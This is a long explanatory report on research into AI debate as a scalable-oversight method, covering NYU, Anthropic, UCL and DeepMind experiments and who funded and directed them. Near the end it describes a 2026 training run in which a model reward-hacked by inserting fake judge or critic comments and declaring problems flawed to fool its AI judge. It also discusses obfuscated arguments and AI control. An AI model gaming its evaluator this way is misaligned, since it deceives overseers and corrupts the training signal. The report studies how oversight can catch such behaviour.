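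Both calculations treat each session as an independent test, but the researchers often used several questions about one story, sometimes ran the same question more than once, and drew on the same 19 people throughout. They found little evidence that particular stories or questions determined the outcomes. When they accounted for differences between judges, the p-value rose to 0.0487.

Accuracy varied widely between judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, while everyone else was right about 80% of the time. It isn't fair to remove the best judges after seeing the results, but doing so shows how much the overall accuracy of 84% depends on a few people.

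A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't collect the debate and consultancy data in parallel. Debates began in February 2023, consultancy in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. People also had much more practice judging debates than consultancies, which may have made debate look better. But participants who had spent months on these stories might have brought some of that skill to consultancy, which would have made debate look worse. Without random assignment, it's hard to know which effect was larger.

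The evidence that debates were shorter is stronger. That difference was far too large to be due to chance, although the timing problem applies to it too. Judges in debates also had a better sense of how much they knew. Their final confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 17 in human consultancy. So debate probably did help these judges, but ten points is only a rough estimate of how much.

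### Why did the third study succeed?

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit when the 2022 studies hadn't. Their debaters always had to expect another round, so a lie that worked at first could still cause trouble later. Their judges could ask about whatever confused them. And because the judges couldn't see the story, they had to pay attention to the debate.

Their early trials give some support to the second reason. In the autumn of 2022, the group tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters decided when to stop. Honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been, which left judges with basic misunderstandings that a single question would have cleared up.

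The studies also made different comparisons. In 2022, the researchers compared people who had arguments with people who had none. In 2023, everyone had arguments, and the researchers compared hearing two sides with hearing one side that was wrong half the time. Two-sided argument could be better than one-sided argument and still no better than a few minutes with the source, so the 2023 result doesn't overturn the earlier ones. The comparison with reading the source matters little, though, if no human can check the source.

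The debaters were different too. The 2022 writers were freelancers working alone, while most of the 2023 debaters had competitive debating experience. Because the group changed all of these things at once, the results can't show which change made the difference.

### Obfuscated arguments and harder questions

OpenAI's experiments had ended with obfuscated arguments, but Michael and colleagues didn't find these to be a significant problem in their debates. They noted that Barnes and Christiano's debates at OpenAI had used a rigid structure of claims and subclaims, with no quotes from a source and no judge taking part. They also noted that OpenAI had picked tricky questions to find the limits of debate, while NYU wanted to know whether debate could help with supervision at all.

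Obfuscated arguments were unlikely to arise from the NYU questions. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story before the judge decided. Whether Pashkov framed the Cubans depends on a few passages, and a debater who has read the story knows where they are. The physics arguments that worried OpenAI could have dozens of steps, any one of which might be wrong. The absence of obfuscated arguments from the NYU debates is therefore weak evidence about how common they would be in science or engineering.

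Michael and colleagues thought that researchers should watch for obfuscated arguments in debates on harder questions. As a fallback, they noted that a judge who can't follow a debate can report a probability close to 50%, so that the debate at least doesn't mislead anyone. In the worst case, judges could side only with debaters who prove their case directly. This would be safer, but it would give up much of what made debate attractive in 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that a judge could trust a claim simply because a capable opponent had failed to refute it.

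The group next tested a much larger gap in expertise. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small trials in which people who had never programmed judged questions about computer code. They saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. The debaters and advisers were AI models. Unlike someone who just hasn't read a story, these judges might not understand the evidence even when they saw it.

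Each trial had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first trial, which used fairly easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. The researchers then switched to harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies.

The models were very bad at arguing for wrong answers. In one question, a program counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world", so the answer was obviously zero. The adviser, which had to defend the answer one, told the judge that the text met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic" in the program. Claude refused to help if the instructions mentioned misleading anyone, and sometimes switched sides to argue for the correct answer. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest debaters then made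 mistakes too.

The researchers dropped the project in this form but didn't count it as evidence against debate. According to the postmortem, if judges can see through a lone dishonest adviser nine or ten times out of ten, the experiment doesn't contain the danger that debate is meant to address. This is reasonable, and 20 debates would have been far too few to settle anything anyway. But if researchers abandon every setting in which consultancy works well, the published comparisons will come mostly from settings in which debate has an easy baseline to beat.

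Better models have since made this kind of experiment more practical. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate improved the judgements of several weaker AI models on code and logic problems, though this is not direct evidence about human judges.

### Were these the right experiments?

Barnes and Irving both criticised the way researchers tested debate after OpenAI's experiments, in mid-2025 comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced new debate rules. Irving thought these later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, and that too few people had studied the problem in detail because nobody saw it.

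Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges to engage deeply with each debate, and researchers to ask whether those judges get the correct answer with very high reliability. Researchers who instead look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that a high standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

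They didn't name the NYU studies, but their description fits the first one well, with its 194 online workers and 90-second limit. It is less fair to the third, in which Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback after every debate and met regularly to go over what had gone wrong. It took them nearly a year to get from the first trials to the final results, which helps explain why they had only 250 sessions with human debaters and advisers.

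Even so, the third study looks weaker by Barnes's standard than by its own. The NYU figure of 84% has a margin of error of about six points, so the true figure was probably below the 90% that OpenAI aimed for. Judges who were at least 95% sure of their answer were right only 88% of the time, and these are the cases in which someone using debate to approve an AI system's work would most want to trust the judge.

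The researchers thought many of the mistakes in debate were avoidable. In 46% of the debates that ended with the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. Making judges wait another round might prevent some of these early decisions. By contrast, 52% of the mistakes in consultancy involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and no simple rule would fix that.

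These percentages come from the researchers' own reading of about 25 mistakes in each format and exclude mistakes by the other side. Stronger debaters would be better at both finding evidence and deceiving, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed strategies that would have beaten the honest ones. They thought that finding out whether such strategies exist might require capable AI debaters trained hard to win.

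The choice of questions also limited the measured reliability. Some QuALITY questions are ambiguous, and a few of the official answers are wrong. The researchers estimated from the debaters' own ratings that even an excellent judge would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time, so no set of debate rules could have shown 99% reliability on this test.

Part of the disagreement is about what the experiments were for. When Barnes raised her doubts about debating stories in 2022, Bowman replied that the group had already accepted that debate would fail in some cases. It wanted to find out which kinds of questions debate usually answers correctly, and whether its failures end in a draw instead of a wrong answer. Answering that requires many debates and a baseline. Studying a few debates closely is better for finding out how a clever liar might win, which is how OpenAI found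 obfuscated arguments.

A test for obfuscated arguments would need questions hard enough that a debater could know an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, and enough debates to measure how often this happens. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said he hoped to see more experiments with people and new datasets designed to probe the problem.

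## How independent of the AI companies were the university experiments?

The university experiments became less independent over time. NYU's first debate study, in April 2022, had no author from an AI company. When its third came out in late 2023, the NYU group's leader was spending most of his time at Anthropic and described NYU's and Anthropic's experiments as parts of one research agenda. The best-known debate study of 2024 had a lead author at University College London and four co-authors at Anthropic.

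### One professor with two employers

Bowman was studying debate before he joined Anthropic. The April 2022 paper had seven authors, six at NYU and one at Stony Brook University. The next month, in a job advertisement titled *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman offered places in a new research centre whose first project was "inspired by AI Safety Via Debate". In it, he warned applicants that he would also be taking a visiting position at Anthropic, so he wanted people who could work fairly independently.

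The centre became the NYU Alignment Research Group, which started with about a dozen members. When Bowman announced it on NYU's website, he called debate and a few related methods some of the best-vetted strategies for alignment, but said researchers had done little to test them. He also planned "sandwiching" experiments, in which people who lack some expertise try to match experts with the help of an unreliable AI.

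In November 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues published an Anthropic experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Michael and colleagues later described NYU's 2023 debate study as a variant of the same design, with human debaters as the experts.

Bowman went on leave from NYU in the summer of 2022. According to his university web page, he has since spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, and has continued to advise research at NYU without taking new students. The junior researchers probably had a lot of freedom. NYU's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 advertisement, offered the successful applicant the chance to develop their own research agenda within scalable oversight.

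The 2023 debate paper lists each author's contributions. All seven authors helped set the overall direction, and Bowman was one of four who designed the experiment. He also secured the funding and helped write the paper. Others built the software, analysed the data and ran the sessions. One of them, David Rein, was also affiliated with Cohere, another AI company, but nothing in the paper suggests that Cohere influenced the work.

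### Who paid, and who gave advice?

In the first study, Parrish and colleagues thanked four funders: Eric and Wendy Schmidt (through the Schmidt Futures programme), Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation. Two are technology companies, but Samsung's money was for a project called "Improving Deep Learning using Latent Structure", which, judging by its title, doesn't seem to have been commissioned to study debate.

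By 2023 the main new funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had also paid for the NYU centre's first project. OpenAI let the researchers use its models for free, including a version of GPT-4 that could take in a whole story at once. On his slides for a talk that December, Bowman listed seven supporters of the NYU work, not including Anthropic or OpenAI. As far as these acknowledgements show, philanthropists, the US government and a few technology companies paid for NYU's research, and no leading AI lab paid the NYU staff.

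The labs had more influence through personal contacts. Michael and colleagues thanked Irving, Christiano and Barnes for comments on a draft of the 2023 paper. As OpenAI's former debate researchers, the three were obvious people to consult, and commenting on a draft is very different from choosing the experiment. Debate was a small field in which most people read each other's drafts, and the same acknowledgement includes Akbir Khan, John Hughes and Dan Valentine, who went on to publish the next major study.

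### The joint agenda

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) told alignment researchers that he was pursuing debate with collaborators at NYU and Anthropic. He credited Tamera Lanham of Anthropic with helping to turn the ideas into a coherent document. It isn't clear whether the document was Anthropic's alone or a joint one with NYU. In his slides, Bowman attributed it to "Bowman and Lanham '23 (Anthropic)", but Ansh Radhakrishnan (2023), who ran Anthropic's debate experiments, called it the "Anthropic-NYU Debate Agenda draft" in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*.

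Bowman and Lanham changed OpenAI's method quite a lot. They wanted the debaters and the judge to have an ordinary conversation, and the judge to consider all of it, instead of narrowing the debate to one small dispute. The judge would practise on many questions with known answers while the debaters trained. If neither debater made a complete and convincing case, the judge could leave the question undecided.

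That last rule was meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, but it made debate less ambitious than the 2018 proposal. Bowman and Lanham aimed only to let the judge learn whatever the debater could fully justify. Bowman said in the talk that "we're stuck" if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any human judge.

The joint agenda continued OpenAI's project but replaced a hard theoretical question with one that experiments could address: whether people reliably reach the truth when someone can explain it to them.

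The dates partly indicate where the new rules came from. Radhakrishnan wrote in late 2023 that the agenda was about nine months old, so it probably began around the start of that year. The NYU group had run its early trials in autumn 2022, and those trials had persuaded it to let judges question the debaters. Some of the agenda's ideas therefore probably came out of work at NYU. But Bowman had already started at Anthropic by then, so we can't tell from the dates whether the ideas came from his work there or at NYU.

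### Anthropic's experiments with trained debaters

NYU and Anthropic divided the work roughly according to the resources each had. NYU had a competitive debate team whose members were keen to be hired. According to its postdoc advertisement, it also had more than 30 high-end computer chips "on a good day". Anthropic had Claude 2, then its best model, and could train it.

Anthropic's earlier attempts at debate went badly because the models didn't engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore simplified the task. Each debater wrote a single essay in favour of its answer and never saw the other side's. The questions were about stories from NYU's QuALITY dataset, and the judge, another copy of Claude 2, couldn't see the story. Software marked which quotations in the essays were genuine.

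Training worked as follows.

1. The debater model wrote one essay for each of the two answers.
2. The judge read both and gave each answer a score.
3. The essay for the preferred answer earned a reward equal to the difference between the scores, and the other essay lost the same amount.
4. In some rounds, the judge was then shown the correct answer and learned to predict it.

Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. The debaters improved by about 100 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 64% of the time. Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Judges that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so the debaters' essays added about 6 percentage points at the start and 11 at the end.

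Bowman presented this as evidence that the system gets better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters become more effective. That is accurate, but the improvement seems to come from training the judge. The accuracy figures compare earlier and later judges across the same mix of debaters. When Radhakrishnan compared weaker and stronger debaters, he saw no strong effect on accuracy. So the experiment didn't show that training debaters to win makes judges more accurate.

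The experiment also had no human judges and no consultancy baseline, and the debaters did not reply to each other. Radhakrishnan was mainly asking whether models like Claude 2 were good enough for debate research, and he thought the results were promising enough to continue.

Anthropic published the work as a forum post. In a comment that seems to be about these experiments, Bowman told a reader that sharing material would be cumbersome and would probably wait for a full paper, which had no date (*All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*). He pointed out that his NYU group had released its data from a similar study.

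### A UCL student, a training programme and Anthropic

The next study is even harder to assign to one institution. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had ten authors with six affiliations between them:

- UCL, where Khan and three others worked;
- Speechmatics, a speech recognition company;
- MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers;
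- Anthropic;
- Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit;
- FAR AI, another safety nonprofit.

Khan led the project. Hughes, of Speechmatics and MATS, ran the experiments with AI judges, and Valentine, of MATS, ran those with human judges. Of the four Anthropic authors, one helped build the software and the other three, Bowman, Radhakrishnan and Ethan Perez, were advisers. The authors credited Perez with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas".

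The funding was just as mixed. A British research council, UCL and a charitable fund supported Khan, and MATS paid Hughes and Valentine for part of the project. Anthropic and FAR AI gave additional funding. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Akbir Khan* also records a $55,000 grant for computing in October 2023.

The study used QuALITY again and hid the stories from the judges, but all the debaters were AI models. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write 300, which kept the total the same. A quotation checker like Anthropic's showed the judge which quotes were real.

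| Judge | No debaters or consultant | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The first column is an easy baseline to beat, because those judges had only the question and two answers. Consultancy is a better comparison. Human judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy, the same gain as in NYU's study. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap.

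Khan and colleagues' results with human judges are in some ways stronger evidence than NYU's. They recruited 30 judges, kept the best 21 after training, randomised the assignments and collected 953 judgements in the final test. They chose the judges partly by how well the judges agreed with each other, without using the correct answers.

They also found that letting the judge ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate. This casts some doubt on one of NYU's explanations for why its third study succeeded when the first two had failed, although AI debaters may have been worse than students at answering a judge's questions.

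### Does persuasiveness help the truth?

The most important result concerned more persuasive debaters, which Khan and colleagues created without further training. In one method, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers created 20 debaters of varying skill this way and ranked them in a tournament.

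Debaters that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves. Greater skill helped both sides, but it helped the honest side more. One can measure how often a debater wins without knowing the correct answers, so this is the kind of evidence one would want before using debate on questions that people can't answer.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Julian Michael criticized this comparison in *Empirical Progress on Debate* because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that trusting will be right only about half the time whatever the consultant does, so the poor result for consultancy may be due more to the judge than to the method.

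Developers had already trained the models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues didn't know whether debate would work with models that try to deceive. The debate result also depends on the checked quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* credited these findings to "the AI startup Anthropic". A PhD student employed by UCL led the work, while Anthropic supplied money, advisers and many of the ideas, so crediting either institution alone is incomplete.

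### What happened after 2024

Bowman led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024, according to his personal website. The group kept working on debate for a while, and in September 2024 it published a study, led by Samuel Arnesen, in which it trained its own debaters. A month later, Michael said that a competitive result would probably require the kind of investment companies make in RLHF, and that well-resourced places might be best able to do it.

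The group still exists. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for outside safety researchers and received $25,000 to spend as it liked. The announcement still lists Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, along with He He and Mengye Ren. It describes research on the long-term effects of highly capable AI and doesn't mention debate.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still works on debate in 2026. Mobile World Live's *Former OpenAI safety co-lead joins rival Anthropic* reported that when Jan Leike moved there in May 2024, he said his new team would study scalable oversight, but that term covers many methods. MATS's mentor profile *Sam Bowman* lists subjects such as red-teaming and deception, but not debate. Most of the public evidence of a debate programme at Anthropic comes from 2023 and early 2024, though the company may be doing work that it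 hasn't published, as it did before 2023.

### Who chose the questions?

One could reasonably see the NYU experiments as Anthropic's agenda carried out at a university. The group's leader worked mainly for Anthropic during the most important study, wrote the agenda with a colleague there, and presented NYU's results as steps towards training models like Claude. Anthropic also had its own reasons to be interested in debate, since Amodei and Askell had both worked on it at OpenAI before moving there. The company would probably have tried debate without a university's help.

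The main problem with this view is that NYU's researchers built QuALITY and ran their first debate study while they were all still in academia, before Bowman did any work for Anthropic. The university also had some influence on the company. Perez, who supplied many ideas for the 2024 study, was a co-author of NYU's first one. In *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, he described himself as a final-year NYU PhD student already working on alignment. Khan and colleagues cite an even earlier study of his, from 2019, in which models tried to win arguments by selecting sentences from a text.

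NYU also published more about its failures with debate than Anthropic did. It wrote two papers about them, while Anthropic's early failures appear in a couple of sentences of Radhakrishnan's post. In a comment on Bowman's announcement, Christiano welcomed the first NYU paper and said it was a shame that people don't normally publish early and negative results. Khan and colleagues could take the dataset, the hidden story and the consultancy baseline for their study from NYU's papers.

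OpenAI posed the original question. NYU researchers chose to test it with long stories before the university had any visible tie to Anthropic. From about 2023, people at NYU and Anthropic chose the next steps together, and because Bowman worked at both, it is impossible to say how much of that choice was academic. The universities' clearest independent contribution was their method for testing debate, which other researchers could copy because NYU had published it.

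## What did Google DeepMind do with debate after 2020?

DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) hired the lead author of the debate proposal and had debate in its plans by 2022, but published no experiments on it until 2024. In those experiments, debate helped most AI judges when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information. In 2026 the company's researchers used debate to train a model, with encouraging results. There is no public evidence that Google uses debate to train the Gemini models it releases.

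### Irving's team

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 or 2020. He was still giving talks about OpenAI's safety work in 2019, and Christiano, who took over the alignment team when Irving left, had also left OpenAI by early 2021. So Irving probably left before OpenAI's last debate experiments ended.

At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment team, one of two groups working on long-term AI safety. The other, the Alignment team, ran many small projects to find promising methods. Irving's team chose fewer projects and tried to make them work with the strongest language models, including on tasks where people would struggle to notice mistakes.

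When the team was hiring in May 2022, it planned to help people supervise AI systems, make a system's explanations match its real reasoning, and search for failures that normal use wouldn't reveal. The team thought each of these needed the others. For example, a model that only has to give explanations people like could decide what to do and then make up a justification.

The team used debate as its example of how to help the supervisors. But it interpreted the idea loosely, as "agents should critique themselves", and expected the final method to differ from pure debate in many ways. It also wanted to hire cognitive scientists, with no machine learning experience required, to run experiments with people. Irving and Askell had made much the same pitch to social scientists three years earlier, when they were at OpenAI.

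The team described its recent safety papers as steps towards this larger plan and said it was building towards debate. In one of them, from 2022, DeepMind taught language models to support their answers with verified quotes. Verified quotes are useful in a debate, but DeepMind's model had no opponent to point out when a genuine quote was misleading. The only papers on the team's list specifically about debate were the two Irving had written at OpenAI.

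DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot from later in 2022, didn't test debate either, because people rated the answers of a single model. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. But when the team also trained it to write poems, it readily wrote horrible ones about racism. He concluded that good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to another. That is a reason to want better supervision, but it doesn't show that debate would provide it.

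DeepMind's first publication devoted to debate seems to have been a theoretical paper in late 2023 that proposed rules called doubly-efficient debate. So for nearly three years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, the company had people who wanted to work on debate but no published results. This fits Irving's later regret that he hadn't managed to get the work started there. NYU published its first two studies during this gap and its third around the end of it. DeepMind may have done unpublished work on debate, but other researchers couldn't have built on it.

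### Nine tasks and four AI judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) published the first experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Irving was not an author and had by then left for the British government's AI Safety Institute, so work on debate at DeepMind had continued without him.

Earlier experiments with AI debaters had mostly used the QuALITY stories, which Kenton and colleagues thought was too narrow. A future AI system may know things that its supervisor doesn't, but it may also be better at mathematics, logic or programming, and a few quotes from a hidden text can't make up for a difference in skill. The team therefore took 128 questions from each of nine sets. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and a wrong one picked at random.

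The debaters were two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. In each of three rounds, both wrote their arguments at the same time. Each produced four drafts per round and submitted the one that Gemini rated most persuasive. The judges were also AI models: the small Gemma 7B, the mid-range GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Because no people took part, the study could run about five million model calls.

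The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. The second comparison matters more in practice, because if the judge does just as well alone, there is no reason to run a debate.

| Kind of question | What the debaters have that the judge lacks | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a text, such as a long story or an explanation of a science problem | The text, and usually more skill | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
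| No text, such as mathematics, logic or college subjects | More skill, except when the judge is the same model | Better | A small gain, no clear difference or a loss, depending on the judge |
| With images, at college level | Nothing, since only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge these | Better | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, which nobody had shown before on questions without a text hidden from the judge. But on the questions with images, the judge did significantly worse after consultancy than when it answered alone, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy is that it harms the judge's accuracy less. Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

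### Why did hidden information matter so much?

A judge that can't see the text and answers alone has to guess from the question. In a debate, the debaters' verified quotes give it facts from the text, which could help it even if it were bad at following the arguments. The gain from debate on these questions therefore combines the value of the arguments with that of a few well-chosen quotes.

All four judges did best when they could read the text themselves. This was disappointing because, in theory, two strong debaters should bring up everything in the text that matters, so a judge who hears them should do about as well as one who reads it. DeepMind's safety researchers later called the shortfall significant.

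Without a hidden text, the debaters can offer only better reasoning, and the judge has to recognise good reasoning that it couldn't have produced. The results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did better alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after a debate.

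Kenton and colleagues thought the two middle judges were the most informative. Gemma was probably too weak to learn from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it wasn't weaker than the debaters. This is reasonable, but of those two middle judges, one had a p-value of 0.037 and the other showed no clear effect. That is weak evidence that debate is better than no help. Kenton and colleagues described the benefit as small or nonexistent. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit over direct answers on a few tasks without a hidden text, but only with judges that were the same model as the debaters.

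The results with Gemma look a little like the threshold that Irving and Askell worried about in 2019, below which a judge is better off without a debate. But developers also train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, and rarely on judging debates, so a model might be a worse judge than its general ability suggests. Kenton and colleagues favoured this second explanation and suggested training models to judge.

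One small result may support them. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding didn't help and tended to hurt. The researchers suspected that the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. If so, the debates contained help that the judges didn't use. But the experiment can't rule out the less hopeful possibility that weak judges can't tell which side's reasoning is better.

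Whether the debates lasted one round or three also made no significant difference. This is surprising if replies expose a liar, but Khan and colleagues had found the same thing in debates about stories. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI judgement, reviews earlier debate studies and concludes that extra rounds don't help and that judges gain little without an information gap.

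Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign for debate. They hoped that models trained to win debates would learn to use the later rounds better, since theirs had only received instructions on how to debate.

### Letting the model choose its answer

In most of these debates, the researchers assigned each side an answer. A company using debate for training would want the model to give the answer it thought best and the judge to notice when that answer was wrong.

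Kenton and colleagues simulated this situation without running new debates. They found which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave by itself, then looked only at the consultancies in which the adviser had defended that answer. For debate, they treated the side defending it as the main debater and the other side as its critic. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

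When a single adviser defended the model's own answer, the judge was about as likely to believe the answer when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions without a text, a judge who believed every answer would still be right 84% of the time, but would never catch a mistake. A model trained with such a judge would be rewarded for its mistakes too.

The judge agreed with the model's choice less often in debate than in consultancy. It rejected more correct answers but was much better at noticing wrong ones. As a result, debate wasn't always more accurate overall. Consultancy did better on questions about a hidden text, and debate matched it on the other questions only with the strongest judge.

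Overall accuracy can be misleading here, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 84 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, and a critic leads the judge to reject 10 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. The judge is now right 82 times instead of 84, but catches half of the mistakes instead of none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. For training, Kenton and colleagues thought catching the model's mistakes was probably more important.

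This experiment was artificial too, because the critic always had to defend the other answer, even when it would have agreed with the first one. The researchers suggested trying a version in which both debaters choose their own answers and may pick the same one, as in the 2018 proposal.

### Do better debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues had found, using stories, that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also tested this on their wider range of questions. Their five debaters were the four models they had used as judges and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four drafts. These debated in 512 one-round pairings, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge.

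All five were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On questions about a hidden text, the judge was also more accurate when the debaters were stronger, although the effect was fairly small. On the other questions, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Khan and colleagues had found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with the debaters' skill. That didn't clearly happen here, so their result may depend partly on the reading task.

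The judge may also have been biased toward writing by Gemini models, since both of the Gemini judges that the researchers tried in this role rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. As with GPT-4 in NYU's experiments, honesty training may have made the debaters worse at defending wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues were still optimistic about debate, mainly because they had not yet used it to train models. Their experiments measured how models argue when told to, while the original claim was about how models would argue after training had rewarded them for winning. That is a fair caveat, but it means the best reason for optimism depended on a training experiment that nobody at DeepMind had published yet.

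### Amplified oversight

By August 2024, the two earlier alignment teams had become part of a larger group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The group had 30 to 50 members, depending on who was counted. Its three main bets were "amplified oversight" (its name for scalable oversight), testing models for dangerous abilities, and working out what happens inside them.

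The group blamed the modest results of the 2024 experiments on the judges. The debaters' arguments seemed quite good, but the judge models weren't very good at evaluating them. The group planned to train AI judges to behave more like human ones and then to train the debaters.

Rohin Shah, one of the group's leaders and a co-author of the 2024 experiments, set a more definite goal in February 2025. He wanted to show by the end of the year that some form of debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic and difficult task. This was one of six goals, and he guessed the group would achieve four or five. He also said the biggest change in the group's plans was much more work on monitoring, especially reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

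*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's fullest account of its safety plans, came out that April. It describes two lines of defence against an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The first is to train the system not to do this. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, for example by monitoring the system and restricting what it can access.

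Amplified oversight is part of the first line of defense. Its goal is to judge an AI's output as well as a person could who understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to think. Shah and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the example of someone trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go. As an example of a solution, they described two copies of a model pointing out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. This is essentially debate, though their summary didn't use the word.

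They also saw a possible role for amplified oversight in the second line of defence. A monitor that uses few resources could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to one that uses more, which might use methods like debate. This could be easier to introduce than debate training because it wouldn't require changing the model.

These were plans, and Shah and colleagues called their approach a research agenda with many unsolved problems. They thought the appropriate safety argument for the models of the time was that those models couldn't cause severe harm even if they tried. That argument doesn't need debate, but Shah and colleagues expected it to stop working soon.

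### Does Google use debate to train Gemini?

Shah gave Wiblin a long interview about DeepMind's safety work. It came out on June 2, 2026, according to the podcast directory Play Podcasts, but Wiblin recorded it in December 2025, so it is better evidence of Shah's views at that time. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google.

In an interview of nearly three hours (transcript: *rohin shah on agi safety*), Rohin Shah mentioned debate only in passing. While explaining why he had long expected reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to become important, he said that "debate just looks pretty pointless if you're not using reinforcement learning." He also named debate as a way to help a supervisor catch a model that is cheating to get a higher reward. Much of that part of the interview was about a different method, which discourages some kinds of cheating even when the supervisor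 can't detect them.

When he talked about how DeepMind would argue that Gemini is safe, he didn't mention debate. In the medium term, he expected the company to rely on "control", which means treating a model as a possibly hostile insider, watching it closely and limiting its access. This suggests that debate was further from use than control, but not that DeepMind had given up on it. Control is supposed to work even if training fails, so a company could want both.

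In August 2026, Shah's group published the training experiment it had been planning since 2024. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They were testing whether debate reduces "reward hacking", in which a model learns to get high rewards without doing the task well.

The model wrote a solution as Alice, then a short criticism of it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The comparison runs had no Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution.

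Without Bob, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It used an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained these fake comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learned. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the researchers considered it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. On a task without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid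 a collapse.

This is much closer to the 2018 proposal than the 2024 experiments were. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed the field in October 2026, credited it as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but noted that nobody had solved the problem of debaters exploiting the judge. DeepMind's researchers had run into this problem in early trials, where Bob won almost every time by writing at great length because the judge was biased towards long criticisms. Limiting him to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

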